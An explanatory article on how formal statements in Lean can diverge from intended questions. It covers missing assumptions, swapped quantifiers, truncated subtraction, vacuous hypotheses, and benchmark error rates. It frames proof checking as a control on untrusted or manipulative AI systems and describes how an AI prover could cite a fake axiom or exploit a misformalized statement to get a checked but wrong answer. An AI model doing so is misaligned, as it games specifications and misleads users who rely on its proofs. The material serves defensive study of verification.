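# Gaps between formal specifications and intended questions in proof-checked AI answers

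## What does a proof checker establish, and what does it leave open?

A formal proof is written in a language with exact rules, and every step is explicit enough for a computer program to confirm. The program, called a proof checker, compares each step with a fixed set of rules and accepts or rejects the proof, which requires no understanding of the subject. Mathematicians use proof checkers to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to confirm that a program or a chip has a required property. AI systems can now write long formal proofs, so a person who does not trust an AI system can demand a formal proof with every answer and discard any answer whose proof the checker rejects.

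A successful check establishes that the proof supports the *formal statement*, a claim written in a formal language. People rarely ask questions in that language, so a person or a machine has to translate their *intended question*, which is what they want to know or have built, as they would explain it themselves. If the translation is wrong, a correct proof can still settle a different question.

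### Answers that come with a proof

The arrangement grew out of proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain requirements, and the recipient checks the proof instead of trusting the sender. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extended the idea to advanced AI. They argue that people could safely use even a system whose workings nobody understands and whose aims may be hostile, provided it must prove that its designs and recommended actions meet the requirements. However intelligent the system is, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood. People would still write the requirements, with AI assistance. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the same idea to single answers under the name "proof-carrying output", with working examples that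 include tax computation and the compliance of self-driving cars. They take as given the *specification*, meaning the formal statement or list of properties that an answer must meet, and explicitly leave its correctness out of scope.

A related proposal applies proof checking to Oracle AI, which *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) defines as an AI system that only answers questions, so that it influences the world only through its user. A very capable oracle might manipulate the user through its answers. Requiring proofs reduces this risk, because a program can check the output without a person ever seeing it. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes an extreme version, in which the oracle may only output proofs of theorems that people fixed in advance, a verifier reduces each proof to a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys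 the verifier. The sceptic in the dialogue grants that this might work but calls it useless, because researchers in the sceptic's field hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want, and most of their work goes into thinking up the theorems. The forum post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes a similar design with a one-bit output and a further limitation. If no valid proof arrives, the user cannot tell whether the answer is negative or the AI failed to deliver a proof.

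All these proposals rely on proofs being easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed. Checking a proof takes one pass through a single string. Tegmark and Omohundro point to MetaMath, a proof system whose verifier is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

Checking the largest formal proofs can take hours of computation, but it requires no human judgement. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in the proof-checking language Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof runs to about 13 million lines, and a full rebuild takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. By contrast, Anthropic recounts that after Andrew Wiles presented the original proof in 1993,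 several mathematicians examined it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took more than a year to repair.

### The question, the statement, the definitions and the proof

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, divided the problem of believing such a proof into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the file contains a valid derivation, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the derived formula means what its author claims. Pollack argued that no machine can settle the second question because the claimed meaning is informal, so a reader has to use their own understanding to compare it with the formula.

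Pollack's example was also Fermat's Last Theorem, which illustrates four things that people conflate when they speak of "a checked proof". The intended question is whether any positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The formal statement is one line of code. The definitions fix what the symbols in that line mean, including which numbers there are and what addition and powers are. The proof is all the reasoning that leads to that line.

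A reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof. According to Pollack, it is enough to read the statement, any assumptions the proof leaves outstanding, and the definitions the statement uses, directly or indirectly. Whatever occurs only inside the proof does not affect the meaning of the result. For example, Anthropic's proof contains results named after well-known theorems by Ribet, Mazur and others, but in an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude describes them as restricted versions, just strong enough for this argument. The restrictions do not weaken the final theorem, but they would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether Ribet's theorem, in its general form, now has a formal proof.

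Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, bases a case for human oversight of AI on a division of labour in which the verifier checks the answer and the human checks the question. Miranda argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof, but that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all, because people may still doubt an unproved claim.

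### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean is a programming language and a *proof assistant*, software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs and check them mechanically. An author writes a statement and then a proof, usually as a series of commands that fill in routine steps. Lean expands these into a complete derivation and passes it to the *kernel*, the small core that accepts or rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as containing the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them for correctness. Users don't have to trust the commands that helped find the proof, because if a bug in one of them produces an invalid derivation, the kernel rejects it.

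In Lean, stating a claim is separate from proving it. A statement compiles if every symbol in it is defined and its parts fit together, so a false statement can compile, much as a false English sentence can be grammatical. For example, "2 + 2 = 5" compiles, but it would become a theorem only with a proof that the kernel accepts, and no such proof exists.

A file can still compile when a proof is missing. The word "sorry" stands in for the missing proof; *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for beginners, starts with the theorem that 2 equals 2 and a "sorry" where its proof should go. The word invokes an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and Lean's documentation notes that this one can prove anything. Users can also declare their own axioms. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, axioms that are false or that contradict one another undermine the foundations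 of proofs. An AI system that could not prove a theorem might declare it as an axiom and then cite it, and the kernel would accept the result.

The defence is to look. Lean records which axioms each proof uses, and a command prints the list. In ordinary mathematics the list should contain nothing beyond three standard axioms, which are:

- propext, by which two statements that imply each other count as equal;
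- Classical.choice, which picks an element from anything that is not empty;
- Quot.sound, which lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

If the entry "sorryAx" turns up, the proof or something it depends on is unfinished.

*Mathlib* is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that it contains over two million lines of code and covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate study. Human experts review what goes into it, so if a statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, experts have already examined what those definitions mean. Learning to read such statements takes modest training. Taylor, who had limited programming experience, reports that about 10 hours of classes were enough to check with confidence that Lean versions of Taylor's own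 papers were correct.

The task grows when Mathlib lacks a needed definition and the *formalizer*, the person or system that writes the formal statement, must supply it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard (2026) reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* that one Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Pollack's rule is to skip the proof, but these lines are all part of the statement, so a reader who follows the rule still has to check them.

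Lean's developers recommend an extra check for AI-written proofs, using a tool named comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* includes unreviewed AI proofs in the category "malicious", its label for code that goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The user writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file. Anthropic ran this test on the Fermat proof, for which humans had written only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. If the statement in the trusted file is wrong, comparator will still accept a proof of it.

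### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero included

Buzzard gives an example of such a line, a short piece of Lean code under the name of Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation it amounts to this:

> For all natural numbers a, b, c and n: if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The formal statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, while Fermat's claim concerned positive numbers. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ are both 0. Other counterexamples include a = 0 and b = c = 5, for which the two sides are equal for every n from 3 upwards.

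The fix is to add the condition that the numbers are not zero. Mathlib's statement includes this condition. *First Reductions Of The Problem* reproduces the n = 3 case, which requires a, b and c all to be non-zero. To guard against this kind of mistake, Anthropic's team had the final build also derive Mathlib's statement of the theorem from their own.

The harm the faulty line does depends on what the user asks for. A user who asks for a proof of it will not be given a wrong answer. The line is a stronger statement than Fermat's theorem, so a proof of it would also prove the theorem. But the line is false, so the kernel will never accept a proof of it. The user keeps waiting for one and perhaps concludes that the problem is too hard.

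Suppose instead that the user does not know the answer and asks the AI to prove the line or its negation, whichever is true. The AI can refute the line with the four numbers above. The kernel accepts the refutation, the list of axioms contains nothing unexpected, and comparator finds the statement unchanged. The user therefore gets a machine-checked answer of "no" to a question whose correct answer is "yes".

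This would fool nobody, because everybody knows the theorem is true, and Buzzard observes that any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the mistake from the code. An open question has no known answer to check the result against, so finding such a mistake depends on somebody reading the formal statement closely.

### From the specification to the intention

Let A be the answer, S the specification and I the intention behind the question. The user's reasoning has this form:

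1. A meets S.
2. Whatever meets S satisfies I.
3. Therefore A satisfies I.

In symbols, S(A) and ∀X (S(X) → I(X)) together give I(A). The proof checker establishes line 1. For a mathematical question, line 2 means that if the formal statement is true, the user takes the correct answer to the intended question from it. For an *artifact*, something the AI designs, such as a program, chip or molecule, line 2 means that anything with all the listed properties is what the user wanted.

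The checker receives S and a proof but not I, so the check has no bearing on line 2. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not whether it is the intended statement. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of proving an unintended statement "specification risk", and it remains the human's responsibility.

The user could make do with a weaker claim than line 2, that this particular A satisfies I if it meets S. That may be enough for a user who can inspect and understand A. But the arrangement was appealing because the user need not trust the *prover*, the AI that searches for the proof, or follow its work. Such a prover can return anything that meets S, including the easiest or strangest option, so the user needs line 2, which covers every option.

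The converse of line 2 is not necessary. S may require more than I does, but it then rules out some good answers or, as with Buzzard's line, all of them.

Line 2 can fail in two ways. A formal statement is *faithful* when it means the same as the text or intention behind it, and a *misformalization* when it does not, whether or not anyone can prove it. A version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros is a misformalization caused by a wrong range of numbers, which is only one of many possible causes.

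An *incomplete specification* lists only properties that the user wants, but it omits others that matter. Sorting is the usual classroom example. *Week 9*, a chapter of a course on programming in Lean, requires a sorting function's output to be in non-decreasing order and to contain exactly the elements of the input, each the same number of times. If a specification included only the requirement about order, a useless program that always returns an empty list would meet it, and the proof would be trivial, because an empty list has no elements out of order. A specification for a molecule or a machine may fail to rule out a harm that nobody thought to list.

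Whether a missing property is a misformalization or an omission from the request depends on what the user said. If the request was "sort this list", a specification that mentions only order is a misformalization, but if it was "give me a list in order", the same specification is faithful and the omission is in the request itself. A reviewer can find a misformalization by comparing the formal statement with the request. When the request itself omits a property, the reviewer has to think of that property without any text to prompt them.

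### What the user still takes on trust

Somebody who receives an answer with a proof, runs comparator, and finds only the three standard axioms still relies on the following.

- The formal statement means what the user meant, and so does every definition it uses, down to what counts as a number.
- If the answer is an artifact, the specification includes every property that matters to the user.
- The facts that went in are true. A proof that a tax bill follows from the declared income and the rules does not show that the income is right, and Avni and colleagues exclude the authenticity of inputs from their guarantee.
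- For anything physical, the mathematical model matches the object. Pollack remarks that a specification of hardware or software always refers to some model of the world, and that no model is complete.
- Lean's logic and its three axioms are consistent. As Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, points out, a verified proof establishes its statement only relative to the axioms and assumptions it uses.
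- The kernel implements that logic correctly, which is usually but not always so: the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records the repair of a bug that let a malicious program prove anything.
- Comparator, the isolated environment it runs in, and the computer underneath all work as they should, and the text on the user's screen is the statement that the kernel checked.

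## How can a formal statement differ from the question?

Lean reports an error when a statement fails to compile, but it gives no warning when a statement compiles but doesn't mean what the formalizer intended. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) calls the first kind of mistake a type error and the second a semantic error. Its examples of semantic errors include a reversed inequality and a dropped assumption.

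Misformalizations also differ in where they begin. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents 7,559 Lean statements mostly from research mathematics, distinguishes three levels. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer translates it incorrectly. At the underspecified level, the text is accurate but leaves out details that Lean needs. At the source level, the text itself is not what its author intended. A Lean expert who doesn't know the subject will find translation errors the easiest to fix and source errors the hardest.

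### Missing assumptions and swapped quantifiers

By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum somewhere on that set. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give a faithful Lean version and two unfaithful ones. The faithful version, lightly reformatted, is:

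```lean
theorem extreme_value {K : Set ℝ}
    (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

- The first line names the theorem and introduces K, a set of real numbers.
- The second line assumes that K is compact. The letters hK are only a label for the assumption.
- The third line assumes that K has at least one element.
- The fourth line introduces a function f from real numbers to real numbers and assumes that it is continuous on K. The colon at the end separates the assumptions from the claim.
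- The last line is the claim: there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) is at most f(x).

Without the third line, the statement still compiles, but it is false. The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it because it has no point at which continuity could fail. But it has no point x at which f could reach a maximum. Mathematicians leave "nonempty" out of the English sentence because nobody asks for the maximum of a function on the empty set. Mohammad and Sheikh also describe a translation that omitted the word "closed" from the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. The function 1/x, on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, is a counterexample because it becomes steeper without limit near 0.

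The other unfaithful version keeps all the assumptions but swaps the two halves of the claim:

```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The altered statement requires only that for every y there is some x with f(x) ≥ f(y), whereas the faithful version requires a single x that works for every y. Because x comes after y in the altered statement, it may depend on y, so a prover can choose x = y and finish immediately. The claim then holds for any function on any set, so the assumptions about compactness and continuity are unnecessary.

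Mohammad and Sheikh report the same error in a machine translation of the Banach–Steinhaus theorem. The theorem concludes that a single number C bounds every operator in a certain family. The translation swapped the quantifiers in this conclusion, so each operator could have its own C. The swapped version only repeats something the theorem already assumes.

### A changed domain

An exercise in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook concerns a vector space V, and the exercise does not specify which numbers V uses as scalars. Earlier in the book, Axler lets the letter F stand for either the real or the complex numbers. ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems with Lean statements, fixed the scalars as complex, as Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, point out. The relevant part of its statement was:

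```lean
[InnerProductSpace ℂ V]
```

The corrected version replaces ℂ with an unspecified number system 𝕜 that satisfies `[RCLike 𝕜]`, a condition both the real and the complex numbers meet. A proof of the original version does not cover the real case, and neither does any later theorem that relies on it. A reviewer who compared the Lean code with the exercise alone could not notice the gap, because the missing information is elsewhere in the book. The experts who curated ProofNet accepted the narrower version.

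A domain can also be too wide, as when Fermat's Last Theorem is stated with zero allowed. Mohammad and Sheikh give a less obvious example, the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. That is, if a map between groups respects their operations and sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. Mohammad and Sheikh treat this as a change of convention with the same consequences, but the monoid version is false. One counterexample maps the whole numbers from 0 upwards, under addition, to the set {0, 1}, where the operation is "take the larger". The map sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. It respects both operations and sends only 0 to 0, yet it sends 1 and 2 to the same place.

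Some changes of domain matter little. Dai and colleagues mention a formalizer that replaced "any field of size 2" with ZMod 2, Lean's name for arithmetic modulo 2. Every field with two elements is a copy of ZMod 2, so the replacement loses no mathematical substance. But Lean treats the copies as different objects, so a user who has another copy must first prove that the result carries over.

### A simplified goal

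Competition problems often have two parts, such as "prove this inequality and determine when equality holds". *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a Lean version of one such problem that kept the inequality but omitted the question of when equality holds. A simple illustration is the inequality (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab) for nonnegative a and b. The full answer also states that equality holds exactly when a = b, which a proof of the inequality alone does not show.

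A small error in a formula can make a problem trivial. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never a whole number. Dai and colleagues found that the benchmark's reference version instead adds n copies of 1/(n + 2), because the term inside the sum does not change with the index. The total, n/(n + 2), is strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive n, so it is obviously not a whole number.

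A formalizer can also narrow a problem by adding an assumption. *CriticLean* (2025) gives the example of a specific numerical value with no basis in the original. Fixing x at such a value turns a claim about every x into a claim about one x.

Lean proves statements, so a question that asks for a value, such as "What is the smallest n with property P?", must be rephrased as a statement. *Formal Conjectures* gives such a question a named slot, which the solver must fill with a value before proving that the value is right. But Lean can express "the smallest n with property P" as a number, so a solver could fill the slot with that expression and prove it correct in a few lines. Someone therefore has to look at the value and decide whether it counts as an answer.

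### A vacuous statement

In formal logic, an implication is true whenever its assumption is impossible. "If 7 is even, then the moon is square" is true, and it would be true with any other ending. A theorem whose assumptions contradict one another is therefore easy to prove, whatever its conclusion.

Nobody writes such a theorem on purpose. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem from the benchmark CombiBench about a repeating sequence W whose shortest period is N, meaning that N is the smallest number of places by which one can shift W without changing it. An early Lean version expressed "shortest" in this way:

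```lean
∀ N' < N, ¬ Periodic W N'
```

This condition requires that no number N′ below N be a period of W. But N′ ranges over the natural numbers, which include 0, and every sequence has period 0 because shifting it by zero places doesn't change it. So no sequence can meet the condition when N is positive. A prover can derive a contradiction from the assumptions and then prove any conclusion without doing the combinatorics. Adding the condition 0 < N′ would fix the statement.

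### A wrong definition under a familiar name

The name of a definition is no guarantee of what it means. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, demonstrates this with small files, one of which defines prime numbers incorrectly. A definition with the same fault is:

```lean
def MyPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
```

The first line declares a property of natural numbers. On the second line, `d ∣ n` means that d divides n, so n has the property if every divisor of n is either 1 or n itself. The usual definition also requires n to be at least 2. Without that condition, 1 counts as prime, and any theorem about MyPrime is about a slightly different set of numbers from the primes. In another of Sonny's files, the plus sign adds an extra 1, so 2 + 2 = 5 has a valid proof. A third file proves the same equation in a number system with only one element, where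 4 and 5 are the same element. Lean's kernel and a separately written checker accepted all three files, so the only way to find out what they prove is to read the definitions.

Sonny's examples are deliberate, but a formalizer that makes a mistake by accident is more likely to pick a real library concept close to the right one. Dai and colleagues mention the use of `Summable`, which means that the terms of a sequence add up to a finite total, for the claim that a sequence has a limit. The sequence 1, 1, 1, … has the limit 1, but its terms don't add up to a finite total. *CriticLean* includes a formalizer that counts ordered lists where the problem asks for unordered combinations, for instance in counting triangles of different shapes. Two triangles with whole-number sides have perimeter 7, one with sides 1, 3, 3 and the other with sides 2, 2, 3. If the formal statement counts ordered triples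 instead, a prover could return the answer 6 with a correct proof of that statement, because each triangle's sides can appear in three orders.

A formal statement can use a different definition without being wrong. ProofNet's original version of an exercise about perfect sets spelled out the condition using cluster points, while a later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that mathematicians move freely between the two definitions, but that in Lean someone must first prove them equivalent.

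### Default values

In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 has no value, and 2 − 3 is not a natural number. Lean's functions return a result for every input of the right type, so its libraries assign default values in such cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero and the real square root of −1 also give 0.

The defaults are convenient because an author can write a/b without first proving that b is not zero. Theorems that need this condition include it as an assumption. However, a formal statement can cover cases that the question implicitly excludes. For example, a mathematician who reads that (a/b) · b = a for all real numbers a and b assumes that b is not zero. In Lean, the claim includes b = 0, where the left side is 0, so it fails for any nonzero a. *FormalRx* (2026) includes this omission, a missing `b ≠ 0`, in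 its error catalogue.

Defaults can also make a false claim true. No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. In Lean, x = 0 does.

### Goldbach's conjecture with truncated subtraction

According to Goldbach's conjecture, every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used Lean's subtraction to build a misleading version, restricted to even numbers from 6 and to odd primes. It amounts to this:

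```lean
theorem goldbach_like :
    ∀ n : ℕ, Even n → 6 ≤ n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧
               Nat.Prime q ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
               (p + q) - n = 0
```

The second line covers every even natural number n that is at least 6. The third and fourth lines require two primes p and q, neither of which is 2. These conditions are all correct and use the standard definition of a prime. The last line should be p + q = n, but it is written as p + q - n = 0.

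With ordinary subtraction, the two conditions are equivalent. With truncated subtraction, p + q − n is 0 whenever p + q is at most n. The pair (3, 3) has the sum 6, which is at most n for every n in the range, so it satisfies the formal condition for all of them. For n = 20, ordinary arithmetic gives 6 − 20 = −14, but Lean gives 0. The proof doesn't have to use a real solution for 20, such as 3 + 17.

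Karazoupis submitted the statement and its proof to Comparator Live, a version of the comparator tool, and they passed all six of its kernel checks. The proof introduced no axioms and left no gaps. Karazoupis then used exact integer arithmetic to test the pair (3, 3) on 999,998 even numbers, and the pair gave the wrong sum for all of them except 6.

The kernels made no mistake, because the formal statement is true. Karazoupis planted this error, so the experiment doesn't show how often such errors happen. A reader who knows about truncated subtraction would probably question the last line, and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture that just says "use 3 and 3" would make anybody suspicious. Karazoupis worries that the same defect could occur in one definition among millions of lines of AI-written code, where the proof would be too long to look suspicious. Karazoupis grants, in line with Pollack's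 rule, that independently checking the final statement and its definitions would rule this out.

### Errors in the source text

Sometimes an accurate translation is the problem. Theorem 1.1 of *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds*, by Frankston, Kahn, Narayanan and Park (2021), concerns a family 𝓕 of subsets of a finite set, where adding elements to a member of the family always produces another member. Pick each element of the finite set independently with probability p. The threshold p_c(𝓕) is the value of p at which the chosen subset belongs to 𝓕 half the time. The theorem bounds it:

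> p_c(𝓕) ≤ K · q_f(𝓕) · log ℓ(𝓕)

Here K is a fixed constant, q_f(𝓕) is another number computed from the family, and ℓ(𝓕) is the size of the largest member that contains no other member. The inequality can fail when ℓ(𝓕) = 1. For example, let the finite set have a single element, and let 𝓕 contain only the subset that includes it. The chosen subset belongs to 𝓕 with probability p, so the threshold is 1/2. But log 1 = 0, so the right side is 0 and the theorem's inequality becomes 1/2 ≤ 0.

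Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, report that the theorem needs the assumption ℓ(𝓕) ≥ 2, which the original paper does not state. They found similar slips in other papers from the same journal, nearly all trivial. One theorem needs n to be at least 3, another needs a set to be nonempty, and one definition has "least" where its author meant "greatest". Their policy was to make the Lean statement match what the author presumably intended, even where that differed from the printed text, and to ask the author when the intention was unclear.

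Many gaps of this kind come from unstated conventions. Browning and colleagues remark that authors in some fields assume without saying so that their sets and functions are measurable, a technical condition that lets one assign them a size. A "solution" of a differential equation may be classical or one of several weaker kinds, and specialists are expected to know which is meant. A formalizer working in Lean has to choose, and one from outside the field may choose wrongly.

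Other source errors are plain mistakes. A problem in the benchmark ProverBench concerns whole numbers with x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Its source gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The pair x = 0, y = 1 satisfies the equation and gives u = 1, but the left side is then √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace the error to swapped letters. The left side should be u + x√3, which for this pair equals 1, the zeroth power. The Lean version repeats the mistake and adds another by introducing u as a number with no connection to y − 2x.

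Failed attempts to formalize a question can also lead to corrections in the original. Problem 978 in a catalogue of Paul Erdős's questions originally asked whether a certain polynomial takes infinitely many values free of high powers. According to *Formal Conjectures*, several attempts to state it in Lean showed that it needed further conditions, which the informal version now includes.

### FaithformBench's three categories

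*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) classifies unfaithful translations differently, by comparing the truth of the input with the truth of the output. Its inputs are single steps of mathematical reasoning, some of them deliberately wrong. A formalizer used to check an AI's reasoning has to carry errors over into Lean, because otherwise the checker cannot find them.

A valid step can become a false formal statement, which Cornish and colleagues call *error induction*. For example, the step "a, b and c are real numbers with a > b and b > c, so a > c" is valid, and a faithful translation of it is true. If the formalizer leaves out b > c, the translation is false.

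If the step instead ends with "so c > a", it is invalid. If the formalizer nevertheless writes a > c in Lean, the formal statement is true and provable. Turning an invalid step into a true formal statement in this way is called *silent correction*. In one of their examples, the step begins from 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version has 51 where the correct number is 45. The formalizer Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement is vacuously true and can be proved despite the wrong number. Given the unaltered step, Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number.

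*Semantic drift* covers the remaining cases, in which the translation keeps the original's truth value but changes its meaning. Cornish and colleagues imagine a formalizer that translates every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1. It never changes a truth value, but it discards nearly everything else in the input.

Silent correction can affect whole proofs as well as statements. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a faulty proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors instead. A user who wanted to know whether the original argument was sound would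 wrongly conclude that it was.

Applying the three categories requires knowing whether the input is true. For example, Karazoupis's statement is semantic drift if Goldbach's conjecture is true and silent correction if it is false.

### Stronger, weaker and incomparable statements

The logical direction of an error matters most to a user who relies on a proof. A formal statement is stronger than the intended claim if the claim follows from it, and weaker if it follows from the claim. The two are incomparable if neither follows from the other. "Follows" has to mean that a short argument leads from one to the other. In strict logic, a proved claim follows from every statement, including 2 + 2 = 4, so all proved theorems would count as equally strong.

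| Change | Formal statement | What a prover can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Nonempty" missing from the extreme value theorem | Stronger | Refute it with the empty set |
| Quantifiers swapped in the same theorem | Weaker | Prove it with x = y |
| Complex scalars only | Weaker | Prove it and leave the real case open |
| Goldbach with truncated subtraction | Weaker | Prove it with 3 and 3 |
| Assumptions that contradict one another | Weaker | Prove it from the contradiction |
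| Triangles counted as ordered triples | Incomparable | Prove that the answer is 6 |

Leaving out a condition can make a formal statement weaker, and so easier to prove, or stronger. The statement becomes weaker when the condition is on something the prover has to supply. For example, Goldbach's conjecture would be trivial if p and q did not have to be prime. But dropping an assumption about something the prover is given makes the statement stronger, because the proof must cover more cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues group missing assumptions with the errors that weaken a statement, which is right only for the first kind. One of their own examples is an exercise about linear maps that lost the assumption that V has finite dimension. They call this assumption essential, but the result holds in any dimension, given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. A proof of the stronger statement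 would therefore settle the exercise too.

A faulty definition has the same effect. If 1 counts as prime, it becomes easier to show that some prime has a given property and harder to show that all primes have it.

A formal estimate can be weaker than the paper's while looking similar. OpenAI has announced a proof, accompanied by Lean code, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared some of the paper's intermediate steps with the code. To control the first m derivatives of one function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker because it uses more information to reach the same kind of conclusion. Other estimates in the code involve a different type of derivative, so they are not comparable with the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues conclude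 that the Lean code does not confirm these steps as written in the paper, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

A formal statement that is too strong can't lead to a wrong answer if the user accepts only a proof. If the prover finds no proof, the user has a reason to recheck the statement, and a refutation is more helpful because it often points to the overlooked case. If the statement is too weak, the prover succeeds, perhaps sooner than expected, and the user has no reason to recheck it. Generating many candidate translations and keeping only those with proofs therefore removes the false ones but keeps those that are easy to prove. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training has a similar effect, because developers train formalizers to produce Lean code that a prover can prove.

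The protection disappears if the user accepts either a proof or a refutation. When a statement is stronger than the intended claim, its negation is weaker than the claim's, so the statement can be refuted even though the claim is true. This happened with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that included zero. A statement that is too weak can be proved even though the claim is false.

A successful proof is some evidence that a formal statement is faithful, but it mainly rules out errors that would make the statement false. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means, and that by far the strongest evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system proved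 the theorem. A faulty definition that left a genuine group off the list would have made the statement false and therefore unprovable, but one that let extra groups onto the list would only have made the theorem easier to prove.

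## How often do formal statements miss the intended meaning?

Reported shares of unfaithful formal statements range from 2% to 60%. The figures cover different mathematics, formalizers and standards of checking, so each should be interpreted in light of its sample and who or what judged it.

### Statements written by experts

A team based mainly at Imperial College London, including Kevin Buzzard, spent ten months writing the 50 Lean statements of AnnalsChallenge by hand. Each one states the main result of a recent paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Browning and colleagues report that the team reviewed every statement in depth for incorrect edge cases, missing assumptions and departures from the paper. The team then had AI models audit each file three times, first with Claude Fable 5, then GPT 5.6 Sol, then Claude again. The models found mistakes in the team's Lean code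 for 11 of the 50 papers (22%). For 7 others, they found that the published theorem lacked a necessary assumption, and for the remaining 32 they found nothing of mathematical significance.

More than a fifth of the statements were wrong even after experts had written and reviewed them, and these were among the easier theorems to state. The team had rated 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard it would be to state the main theorem using Mathlib. Of the 50 they chose, 47 came from the two easiest grades and none from the two hardest. They corrected the mistakes before releasing the statements in August 2026, and by October nobody had found another.

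The Formal Conjectures collection is larger but gives only a rough figure. Browning and colleagues count 3,604 statements in it as of 2 October 2026, and 511 merged fixes for misformalizations, or about 14 fixes per 100 statements. This isn't an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes, one fix can cover several statements, and some errors presumably remain. The denominator is also uncertain, because the collection's own paper counts 7,559 Lean statements, which would halve the ratio.

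### Errors in benchmarks

Developers test provers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of formal statements to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search these statements for common hazards, such as division by a number that might be zero. They ran the programs on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings, most of which are only warnings. On ProverBench, an AI model that reread the surrounding code dismissed about a third of them.

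The programs certified the fault mechanically for 398 findings, for example by producing a counterexample. Half of the 398 come from a check for axioms, all of them in ProverBench. Neither total gives the share of faulty statements, because one statement can trigger several findings and the versions overlap (the benchmark miniF2F appears seven times). The programs also don't compare a statement with the informal problem, so they miss any error that leaves the Lean code looking ordinary.

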